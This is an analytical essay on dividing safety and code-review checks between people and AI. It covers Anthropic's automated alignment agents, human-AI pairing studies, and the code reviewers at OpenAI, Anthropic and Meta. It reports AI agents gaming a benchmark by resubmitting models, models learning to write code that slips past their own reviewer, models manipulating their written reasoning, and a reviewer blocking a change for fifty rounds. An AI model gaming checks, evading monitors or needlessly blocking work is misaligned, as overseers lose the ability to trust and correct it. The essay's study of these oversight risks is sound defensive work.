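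The human participants were 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had already written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the researchers' 30 ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them.

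The size of the agents' lead is harder to establish. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. But the 85% is an average over the best method from each run, while the 20% is an average over all six people's ideas. In the summary's comparison of the best method from each side, the agents' method is 20% better. The people also submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, whereas the agents could test and revise theirs, typically more than 150 times. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. For these reasons, they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

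The fixes may also have weakened the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their full report shows that the test could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts was included in the reported results.

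In October 2026, Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reported that Anthropic's automated system beat human participants in all but one of the tests.

### Work that is hard to judge

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This condition separates work with a measurable outcome, where a test or a later event can show whether an attempt succeeded, from work that is hard to judge, where someone's opinion is the only way to assess the result.

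The benchmarks don't fully meet the condition, because a language model grades some of them, as well as the Petri audits. But the agents couldn't see the test questions, and several different measures improved together, so a mistake by one grader is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The agents' success does not carry over to work that is hard to judge, because their method depends on the score. They made many attempts and kept whatever scored well. If a person's opinion replaces the score, the same procedure also keeps the attempts that fool the person. If a reader wrongly approves one useless proposal in twenty, a researcher who submits one useless proposal has a 5% chance of getting it through, but agents who submit 150 will get seven or eight through on average. On a benchmark, a second test that the agents haven't seen would expose most of these. For work that is hard to judge, the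 only available check may be a second reader, who may well find the same proposals convincing.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make a related argument about alignment research as a whole, which contains many such tasks (they call them "fuzzy"). They argue that handing the research to AI agents could produce safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. A developer could then release a misaligned model without meaning to.

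A single check can include both measurable work and work that requires judgement. A reviewer can test whether a code change lets strangers read other people's conversations, but it is hard to judge whether the feature is worth its risks. A lab can measure a model's score on a deception benchmark, but it has to judge whether the benchmark covers the deceptions that matter. Anthropic concedes that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. Comparison allocation can use evidence to assign the measurable part of a check to people or models. A lab can't establish which of them is better at the part that requires judgement, and a model's good record on the measurable part is little evidence of how well it would do there.

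Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on supervising models that are stronger than their teachers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human team on the experiment's measure, but the results disappeared in production, according to The Decoder.

### When a pair does worse than its better member

Many labs will want a person and a model to do the check together rather than choose between them. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. These experiments provided 370 comparisons.

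Hedges' *g* expresses each comparison as the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second difference is small, but it means that, on performance alone, the average experimenter would have done better to use only the stronger party.

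The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%.

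In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The pair's accuracy then depends on what the person does with right and wrong advice. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of its wrong answers that the person fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils:

pair's accuracy = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*, and a person reviewing its answers fixes a fraction *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction *s* of the right ones. The pair beats the AI alone only if *f*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the AI is right 73% of the time, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The hotel result would follow if, in every 100 reviews, people fixed 9 of the AI's 27 errors but spoiled 13 of its 73 right answers. If the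 AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. As models improve, a person who makes the final decision therefore needs to be better at telling the model's wrong answers from its right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at the task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

The losses were concentrated in tasks that end in a choice between a few options (*g* = −0.27), as code review and most other safety checks do. Pairs that created something, such as a text or an image, did better, though their gain was not statistically significant. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, as function allocation recommends. Those pairs did slightly better than the better member alone, but with so few cases this could easily be chance.

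Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears if one looks only at the studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, attribute the loss to the way the experiments were set up. In the 74 papers, they found that the typical participant did about 30 trials, with no practice and without learning the right answers. Only 10 papers included feedback. Where participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human–AI pairs did clearly worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the pairs tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though that estimate is uncertain and rests on only 24 comparisons.

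This explanation is plausible, since people can hardly learn when to trust a model if nobody tells them when it was wrong. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so some other difference between the studies may have caused the result. A lab could easily test this by planting flaws in its review queue, telling a random half of its engineers afterwards which ones they and the model had missed, and comparing the two groups a month later.

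The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pairs again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The agents may have misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, but the agreement with the earlier, manual analysis is reassuring.

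Dividing the task between the person and the AI was associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation and that the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, it is the most direct evidence so far that function allocation is worthwhile.

Results also vary widely by task. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied teams checking whether social science findings could be reproduced. Teams with AI help did no better than teams without it.

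These averages describe only a person who sees the AI's answer and then decides. Berger and colleagues note that pairs reliably gain when the person and the AI judge separately and a formula combines their answers. In code review, the engineer could read the change before seeing the model's comments, and the software could hold back any change that either of them flagged. The engineer then couldn't dismiss a correct warning or lean on the model's report (automation bias). However, the lab would have more false alarms to handle, because it would get both the engineer's and the model's.

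### What a comparison has to hold fixed

A lab that wants to use such measurements for its own checks should give people and models the same items and the same information about them. If the engineers can look up past incidents and the model gets only the edited lines, the test measures access to information as much as ability. The items should also be new, since a model may have memorized public code and its known flaws during training.

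Measuring recall also requires knowing which flaws are present. Researchers can plant flaws for this purpose, but the test is useful only if those flaws resemble ones that occur naturally. If a model writes the planted flaws, the same model may find them unusually easy to spot.

Time is harder to equalise, because an hour of a model's work is not comparable to an hour of an engineer's. In Anthropic's experiment, the people had eight hours and the agents had 48. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding graphics processors, and paid their researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. A lab can equalise either hours or spending, as long as it chooses which beforehand and gives both sides the same chance to see their scores and try again.

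The base rate of flaws can change which checker makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model catches 90% of flawed code changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, while an engineer catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. On a test set with 100 flawed and 100 sound changes, the model makes 20 mistakes and the engineer makes 32. In a real queue of 1,000 changes with 10 flawed ones, the model makes 100 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms, and the engineer makes about 23.

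If one change in a hundred is flawed, a test with a realistic base rate would need 10,000 changes to include 100 flawed ones, which is too many for people to read. The lab can instead measure recall and false alarms on a test set with many flaws, and then calculate how many mistakes to expect in its own queue. This calculation assumes that engineers read equally carefully in both settings, but they probably read less carefully when flaws are rare, which is one more reason to also plant some flaws in the live queue.

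## OpenAI's automated code reviewer

At OpenAI, a model reviews every code change that engineers submit. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built this reviewer and what happened once engineers began using it. The reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which also writes code. It comments on each change, and the engineer who wrote the change can act on the comments or ignore them. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside developers.

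### What the reviewer sees

Most earlier attempts at automated review gave a model only the edited lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but many flaws can't be detected from the edited lines alone. For example, a new page might let users download old conversations without checking whose they are. To find out whether another part of the server already makes that check, a reviewer needs to see the rest of the codebase. If it can also run the code, it can request another user's conversation and see whether the server returns it.

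OpenAI's reviewer can search the codebase and run code. To see how much this helped, Trębacz and colleagues had people judge its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the edited lines and default instructions, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could search the codebase and run code, it caught more of the critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results again.

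Trębacz and colleagues say little about the reviewer's training. Codex was trained to review code as a separate task, and OpenAI wanted it to raise only problems a developer would want to fix. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) explained that OpenAI also wanted the reviewer to treat code the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, because agents write a growing share of the code.

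The judges were experienced software engineers, but they found it hard to tell whether a comment was right when they didn't maintain the code. Trębacz had the same trouble even with familiar code. More than once, a comment looked wrong until an hour of digging showed it was right. A test that relies on quick ratings will therefore count some correct comments as false alarms. Partly for this reason, OpenAI also measures what code authors do with the comments in practice.

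### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues knowingly accepted a modest loss of recall for higher precision, because developers bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, and it catches nothing if they all do. A team can adjust this balance by telling the reviewer to report only the most certain and serious problems or to share as many findings as possible, and it can store these instructions in the codebase.

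They also give a rule for when a comment is worth an engineer's attention. The reviewer should make comments that maximise:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later repairs, that any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and that a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with probability *p* of being correct then saves an average of 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) minutes, or 70*p* − 15. It breaks even at *p* = 15/70, which is about 21%. A comment with an even chance of being correct saves an average of 20 minutes.

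The break-even point depends heavily on what is at stake, as these invented cases show:

| Subject of the comment | Saved if correct | Time to check | Lost to a false alarm | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bug | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 21% |
| A bug that is hard to confirm | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |
| An untidy variable name | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Never |
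| A leak of private conversations | 40 hours | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.6% |

The third row is consistent with a remark by Trębacz and colleagues that a correct comment about style, such as one about a typo in a private research notebook, can have negative value. The last row fits less well with putting precision first. On these figures, the reviewer should warn of a possible leak even when the warning is almost certainly wrong. But an engineer would read about 160 false alarms for every real leak, and would probably stop reading the warnings long before the real one. The 10 minutes in the formula don't include this loss of trust. A lab could send unlikely but serious warnings to a security engineer or a second model, and show the code's author only the likelier ones.

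The rule also has no term for flaws that the reviewer misses. Suppose one reviewer makes 10 comments on a batch of code changes and 8 are right. With the figures for an ordinary bug, its comments are worth 8 × 60 − 10 × 5 − 2 × 10 = 410 minutes. If another reviewer makes 30 comments on the same batch and 15 are right, its comments are worth 600 minutes. Both totals are the same whether the batch contained 20 flaws or 200.

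A review with no comments can also do harm. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz said in the talk that some people had already begun to do so. If engineers would have caught 60% of the flaws the reviewer misses, but stop reading whenever it has no comments, then each missed flaw that takes 60 minutes to repair adds an expected 36 minutes of repair work. To include this harm in the formula, a lab would need to know how many flaws the reviewer misses, which it can't learn from the comments alone.

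### A stricter checker for training

OpenAI uses a different checker to train its coding models. The model writes code, the checker scores it, and training reinforces whatever scored well. If the checker misses a bug, the model learns that code with such a bug is acceptable, whereas a false alarm spoils only one score among a great many and interrupts nobody. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want this checker to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept that it will be oversensitive.

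The training-time checker can also use extra information about the task that specifies what the code is supposed to do. The reviewer that engineers see has to infer this from the change and the codebase, where requirements are often incomplete and conventions keep shifting. It therefore has to avoid holding the code to an intention the author never had.

Using one checker both to train coding models and to advise engineers could harm both uses. A model trained too hard against a checker may learn to write whatever the checker rates well, such as overcautious or stylised code that frustrates the people who read it. For function allocation, "finding bugs in code" is therefore too broad a task to assign. An oversensitive checker is better for training but worse for advising an engineer, and a single ranking of checkers by skill would hide this difference.

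### Code from the reviewer's own model

The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code edit, compared with 53% of the comments on changes that people wrote. Both rates are shares of comments, so they don't measure what share of changes needed repair.

The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. OpenAI has reason to think this can work because reviewing a change may take less computation than writing one. A model often has to try many approaches to write a correct change, but it may need only one good guess and a test to show that a change is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues measured this by limiting how much text the reviewer could generate. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious flaws in the code even when limited to a small fraction of the text the writer had used. Raising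 the limit mostly reduced false alarms.

However, the reviewer found fewer of the known flaws in model-written code than in human-written code, and its recall there fell faster as the budget shrank. The model may tend to overlook the kinds of mistake it makes, or the flaws left in Codex's code may be harder to find because Codex has already tested its work and removed the easy ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

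The test also can't detect the most worrying kind of blind spot, a kind of flaw that both the current reviewer and the earlier generation overlook. The known flaws came from comments that the earlier generation made and people confirmed, so flaws that both overlook are missing from the test and don't lower the measured recall.

Trębacz also raised the possibility that the model will learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer, which could happen without any plan to deceive. Training discourages the mistakes that the training-time checker catches but not others, so the mistakes that remain are increasingly ones it can't detect. A reviewer with the same weaknesses will miss them too. Keeping the two checkers separate gives some protection, but how much depends on how different they are.

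OpenAI originally presented code review as one of several layers, alongside methods such as reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the ability to rely on chains of thought as "progressively diminishing". Newer models can manipulate their written reasoning and can finish some complex tasks without producing any. This makes checks of the finished work, including code review, more important.

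### How much a second checker adds

The value of a second checker depends on which flaws it misses as well as how many. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the miss rates of two checkers, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. *ρ* is zero if the misses are independent and rises as the two checkers tend to miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss a flaw is:

P(both miss) = *q*₁*q*₂ + *ρ* × √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

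This is the definition of correlation, rearranged for two events that either happen or don't. If one checker misses 20% of flaws, the other misses 30% and their misses are independent, then both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of flaws. If *ρ* is 0.5, the square-root term adds 0.5 × 0.18, or about 9 percentage points, so both miss about 15%. Adding the second checker therefore cuts the miss rate from 20% to about 15%, rather than to the 6% expected if their misses were independent.

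A weaker checker can therefore be the better addition. Suppose that a lab already has a reviewer that misses 20% of flaws and is choosing a second one:

| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the existing reviewer | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | 20% | 0.7 | 15% |
| A different model | 40% | 0.1 | 10% |
| A fully independent checker | 75% | 0 | 15% |

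Alone, the different model misses twice as many flaws as the copy, but using it leaves a third fewer flaws undetected overall. Even a checker that catches only a quarter of the flaws would leave as few undetected as the copy does, if its misses are independent. Comparison allocation would choose the copy over both because it ranks candidates by how well each works alone. A lab has to measure *ρ* separately by giving both checkers the same flawed changes and counting how often they miss the same ones.

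Nobody has published such a count for OpenAI's writer and reviewer. A developer who writes as paddo has published some rough evidence about Anthropic's models. In a test that replayed old code changes, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company succeeded. The test was about writing code, but it shows a model can make the same mistake on every attempt, so more attempts by the same model would not have helped.

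The same developer also looked at 51 reviews in which another company's model checked a code change that Claude had already reviewed (paddo, 2026, *Claude Reviewing Claude*). In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment system timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files. About one in four of the second model's findings were false alarms.

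These numbers are rough, as the developer admits. A single large change accounted for 12 of the 29 serious results, some of the code had changed between the two reviews, and Claude itself decided which findings were real. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs by looking again. Without that comparison, it is unclear from the logs how much of the benefit came from using a different model.

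A model from another company may also be too similar. In Kim and colleagues' study of referees, models from three companies repeated one another's criticisms about four times as often as they repeated a person's. A human reviewer who catches only a modest share of the problems may therefore still be useful, as long as they read the code before seeing the model's comments.

### Whether the reviewer has weakened

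OpenAI watches for signs that its reviewer is becoming less effective on code written by its own model. Trębacz and colleagues write that there is "no clean direct measurement" of this, so they compare how often the reviewer finds something worth fixing in changes written by Codex with how often it does in those written by people. They judge the reviewer similarly effective on both and conclude that oversight has not meaningfully weakened. They also report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive.

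These results are reassuring about the comments the reviewer makes, but they are much weaker evidence about the flaws it misses. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 of 100 flaws this year and 40 of 100 next year, and authors act on half of its comments in both years. The share of comments that lead to an edit stays the same, even though the reviewer misses three times as many flaws in the second year.

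The difference between 46% and 53% is also ambiguous. The reviewer may be wrong more often about Codex's code, or developers may care less about code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of changes differ in ways that could bias the comparison. They don't report how often the reviewer comments on human-written changes, so the 36% can't be compared with a human rate.

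The fall in later bug fixes is better evidence, because a flaw missed in review can lead to a later fix. But Trębacz and colleagues don't say how large the fall was, and improvements in the models that write the code could have caused it. Counting bug fixes also leaves out flaws that nobody has noticed yet, such as a security hole or a flaw that a model hid on purpose.

A lab could better estimate how often the reviewer misses serious flaws by randomly sampling 500 code changes that it passed without comment and having engineers and another company's model read them closely. If 2% of such changes contain serious flaws, the sample would include about ten, enough to show roughly how common they are and whether Codex's changes have more of them. The engineers would spend days on code that is mostly fine, and the audit would still miss flaws that neither they nor the other model can detect.

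### From commenting to blocking

Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of an article in the software publication The New Stack, reports that by September 2026 every OpenAI engineer's code change went through an automated security review that could block the merge without human involvement. This may not be the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described. OpenAI's documentation page *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* lists Code Review and Security Review separately, and the reported power to block belongs to the security review.

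If the reviewer can block a change, the author can no longer ignore a correct warning. This matters because authors left the code as it was after about half of the comments in 2025, and some of those comments were presumably right. However, a false alarm then holds up the change until the author satisfies the reviewer or somebody overrules it. If a false alarm takes up 60 minutes instead of 10, the break-even point rises from 21% to 54% for an ordinary bug, but only from 0.6% to 2.6% for the leak of private conversations. So it makes sense to give a model a veto over security flaws before ordinary bugs.

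Letting a model block changes is also safer than letting it approve them alone. Suppose an engineer misses 30% of flaws and the model misses 20%. If the engineer must approve each change and the model can block it, a flaw gets through only when both miss it. This happens 6% of the time if their misses are independent and about 15% if the correlation between them, *ρ*, is 0.5. If the model can approve changes alone, its review replaces the engineer's, and 20% of flaws get through.

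This advantage disappears if the engineers stop reading because they expect the model to block anything dangerous. According to Four Signals, OpenAI's benchmarks rate its review models as "superhuman" at finding security flaws and other errors. Thibault Sottiaux, who co-wrote the 2025 account, argues that people can now concentrate on earlier discussions of what the code should do. That may well be a better use of their time. Someone who asks at the planning stage how the server will check whose conversation it is sending could prevent the leak. But if nobody reads the finished code, the lab again has only one checker. The 2025 account called the reviewer a support tool and said it did not replace careful judgment.

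Anthropic also lets its reviewers block a merge. Claude writes about 90% of the code for the team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding agent. As Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, several agents check each change for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the findings that survive go to the change's author in order of severity. A separate security review follows, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

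Voting reduces false alarms, but less than it would if the voters' errors were independent, because the voters are all Claude. If five voters each misjudge a finding 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so five votes are no more accurate than one.

An AI reviewer can also block a change for too long when another agent does the repairs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one of the team's changes went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Paddo reports that the team now stops the process after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider. The team also turns every past incident into a test case, and keeps an alteration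 to the reviewer only if it raises the reviewer's score on these tests. Unlike OpenAI's formula, these tests count misses, at least those that later caused incidents.

Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. That is a good result given how much more code the team had to review, but the total number of undone changes may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes than before. The models writing the code may also have improved over the summer, and the team can only undo the mistakes it notices.

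### Claude Ship and the power to approve

In November 2026 Anthropic began offering much of this process to customers as Claude Ship. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) divides the work on a submitted change into finding problems, fixing them, and deciding whether to merge. Claude Ship has an agent for each task. Code Review looks for problems. PR Steward fixes them, along with failing tests and conflicts with other people's edits, but can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals gives or withholds approval under a policy the customer's team has written (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person's sign-off for others.

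Claude can therefore write a routine change, review it, repair it and approve it. The separation between the agents prevents some abuses, since the agent that repairs the code can't also approve it. This separation doesn't protect against correlated errors, because every agent may misunderstand the same line in the same way. As a further safeguard, the command that individual developers use to start the process refuses to commit pending edits to the files that contain Claude's instructions and review rules. A developer has to commit those edits separately, so a change to the rules can't be included unnoticed with the rest of the work.

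Anthropic's *Claude Ship* recommends an observation period for customers deciding whether to trust Claude Approvals. During this period, Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing. Once its decisions match those of the team's own reviewers, the team can let it enforce the policy. This applies comparison allocation to the team's real work, which is better than relying on a general benchmark.

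Agreement with the reviewers is a poor test of whether Claude is right. If 2 in 100 changes are flawed and the reviewers approve all 100, Claude can match them perfectly by approving everything. The reviewers may also have read Claude's comments before deciding, in which case some of the agreement may reflect Claude's influence on them. A team could avoid both problems by adding deliberately flawed changes to the queue and hiding Claude's comments from the reviewers during the observation period.

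## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk code changes

Meta (2022) wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception", and the reviewer was another engineer. That rule became hard to keep once agents began writing code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise. The changes that people merged also grew longer, with 105.9% more significant lines per change. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly three times as much code per developer. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

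Meta now lets RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approve and merge some code changes that no one but their author has reviewed. RADAR handles only code, and Meta's product risk assessments follow a separate process. Meta allocates code reviews by risk, with low-risk changes going to RADAR and riskier ones to a person, even though the task is the same. It therefore has to find changes so safe that it hardly matters who reviews them, but it doesn't have to establish whether engineers or models are better reviewers. On Price's plot, these changes fall where person and machine are both acceptable and the designer can choose by cost.

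### One change, step by step

Imagine that an agent deletes a function that no other code uses. At Meta, many such changes come from RACER, an agent that works from runbooks, which are stored instructions for one kind of job. At the time of the study it merged about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without any human revisions. The deletion goes through six steps:

1. **Classification.** RADAR identifies whether a person or a program wrote the change, and which program. This one came from a RACER runbook for removing unused code.
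2. **Eligibility.** Over the past 60 days the runbook must have caused no incidents (serious faults in a running product), and people must seldom have rejected its changes or undone them after merging. It also needs enough merged changes for that record to mean something, and it must be under its daily limit, which can be anywhere from 10 to 2,000 changes. The change itself must not touch excluded code.
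3. **Risk score.** A model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. If the runbook is on a list of those with strong safety records, the change must be among the safest 50% of all changes. Otherwise it must be among the safest 20%.
4. **Review by a language model.** The model reads the code and sorts each edit into predefined categories. Removing unused code, reformatting and adding tests count as safe. Bugs, security holes, slow code and large structural changes are risk signals. The model approves only if every edit is in a safe category, there is no risk signal, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
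5. **Automatic tests.** The usual tests have to pass.
6. **Delay.** The change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. If nobody does, RADAR merges it.

A change that fails at any point goes to a human reviewer.

The confidence rating in the fourth step is hard to interpret. When Meta's researchers built the risk score, they decided against simply asking a model for a number, because the numbers might not mean the same thing from one change to the next. Newer models may be more consistent, but a rating of 8 is useful only if Meta knows how often changes rated 8 turn out to be harmful.

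The delay corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless a person vetoes it in time. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so most of them probably merge without anyone looking at them.

The requirements depend on who or what wrote the change:

| Source of the change | Required risk score | Does a language model read each change? | Why Meta trusts the source |
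|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer | Safest 5%, by default | Yes | The engineer's role, experience and on-call duty |
| A runbook with a strong record | Safest 50% | Yes | 60 days without an incident |
| Other runbooks and AI programs | Safest 20% | Yes | Meta has vetted the source |
| A program that applies a fixed rule, without AI | None | No | Meta has approved the program |

The last row describes the oldest kind of automation. If a program renames one function throughout the codebase, it makes the same edit every time, so people can check the program once instead of reading thousands of identical edits. But any mistake in the program will be repeated in every edit.

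The default is much stricter for engineers than for a runbook, probably because a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, so its record is a good guide to its next change, while an engineer's next change could be anything. Engineers must also belong to an on-call rotation, in which they take turns dealing with failures, and interns must have been at the company for at least 60 days. A change that passes these checks can merge immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. The engineer can always choose to wait for a human reviewer before merging.

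Adams and colleagues acknowledge that classifying changes by author has a weakness, because engineers use AI to write changes that count as their own. If an agent wrote the page that lets users download old conversations without checking whose they are, and an engineer submitted it, RADAR would treat it as the engineer's work. The language model ought to flag the missing check, since ways around a login are among its risk signals. If it doesn't, the page could still merge without a second reader if its risk score is low enough. A score based partly on the code may miss the same flaw as the language model, which is another example of correlated errors.

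Each organisation within Meta can also set its own thresholds. One has loosened its threshold for automated changes so much that the risk score filters out hardly any of them, and the organisation relies on the language model's review instead.

### What always goes to a person

RADAR excludes some changes from automatic approval regardless of their risk score. The clearest example is changes to code that affects financial reporting, which Meta calls "SOX-scoped". The name comes from the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that requires listed companies to maintain controls over their financial reports and vouch for them. Even a one-word correction to this code that couldn't cause an incident goes to a person for review, because the company must be able to show that its controls worked, and a low predicted risk doesn't show this.

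Open-source code is also excluded. The general reason Adams and colleagues give for these exclusions is that such areas have constraints that require human judgment. Another reason for excluding open-source code may be that other organisations copy and run it, so Meta can't undo a mistake everywhere by fixing its own servers.

An automated source can lose its eligibility because of its record. Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that edit sensitive areas. If two runbooks make the same kind of edit and one has a history of reverts (merged changes that somebody later undid), RADAR blocks that one and lets the other through. This is cautious but a little arbitrary, because the blocked runbook may have been unlucky, and a new one with the same flaw can appear safe until it causes its first incident.

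RADAR also rejects runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", to prevent automated changes to the testing machinery without human oversight. The tests are one of RADAR's safeguards, so an automated change that weakened them would make every later approval less reliable. Matching names is a crude check, since a runbook that edits tests could have a name that contains none of these words.

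### How well the risk score works

Meta originally built the risk score so that teams could merge the safest code changes during sensitive periods, such as the holiday shopping week. Some teams used to stop merging code at these times because an outage would be especially damaging and fewer engineers were around to fix it. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on its products. About 20 of the company's tools now use the score.

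To score the risk of code changes, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*) took a language model already trained on Meta's code and trained it further on past changes, each labelled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. The risk score for a new change is the probability the model assigns to a label of 1. They compared this model with an older statistical model that used about a dozen facts, such as how many files a change touched and whether those files had caused incidents before. The test set had 181,052 later changes, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused incidents.

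| Changes flagged | Incidents caught by the older model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Adams and colleagues illustrate the score's purpose with a better result, in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 0.2% of all changes cause incidents, a batch of 100,000 will include 200 that do. Of the 10,000 flagged changes, 120 (1.2%) will cause incidents, which is six times the average rate. Of the other 90,000, 80 (about 0.09%) will cause incidents.

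A flagged change is more than 13 times as risky as an unflagged one, so a reviewer who has time for only 10,000 changes should read the flagged ones. But nearly 99% of flagged changes are harmless, and 40% of all incidents come from changes that the score did not flag. The score is useful for choosing which changes to review first but much less useful for deciding which can go unread, which is why RADAR also requires a change to pass several other checks.

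RADAR's thresholds are percentiles, so they limit risk only relative to other changes. If AI-written code made every change at Meta twice as risky, half of all changes would still be among the safest 50%. Meta itself would have to notice the rise in incidents and tighten the threshold.

The other limit is that Abreu and colleagues trained the model on changes from 2022 and early 2023, when every change had a human reviewer. The labels therefore show only which changes caused incidents after review. Some kinds of change may have had a good record because they are harmless, and others because reviewers reliably caught their mistakes. Both would get low risk scores, but only the harmless kind is safe to merge without a reviewer.

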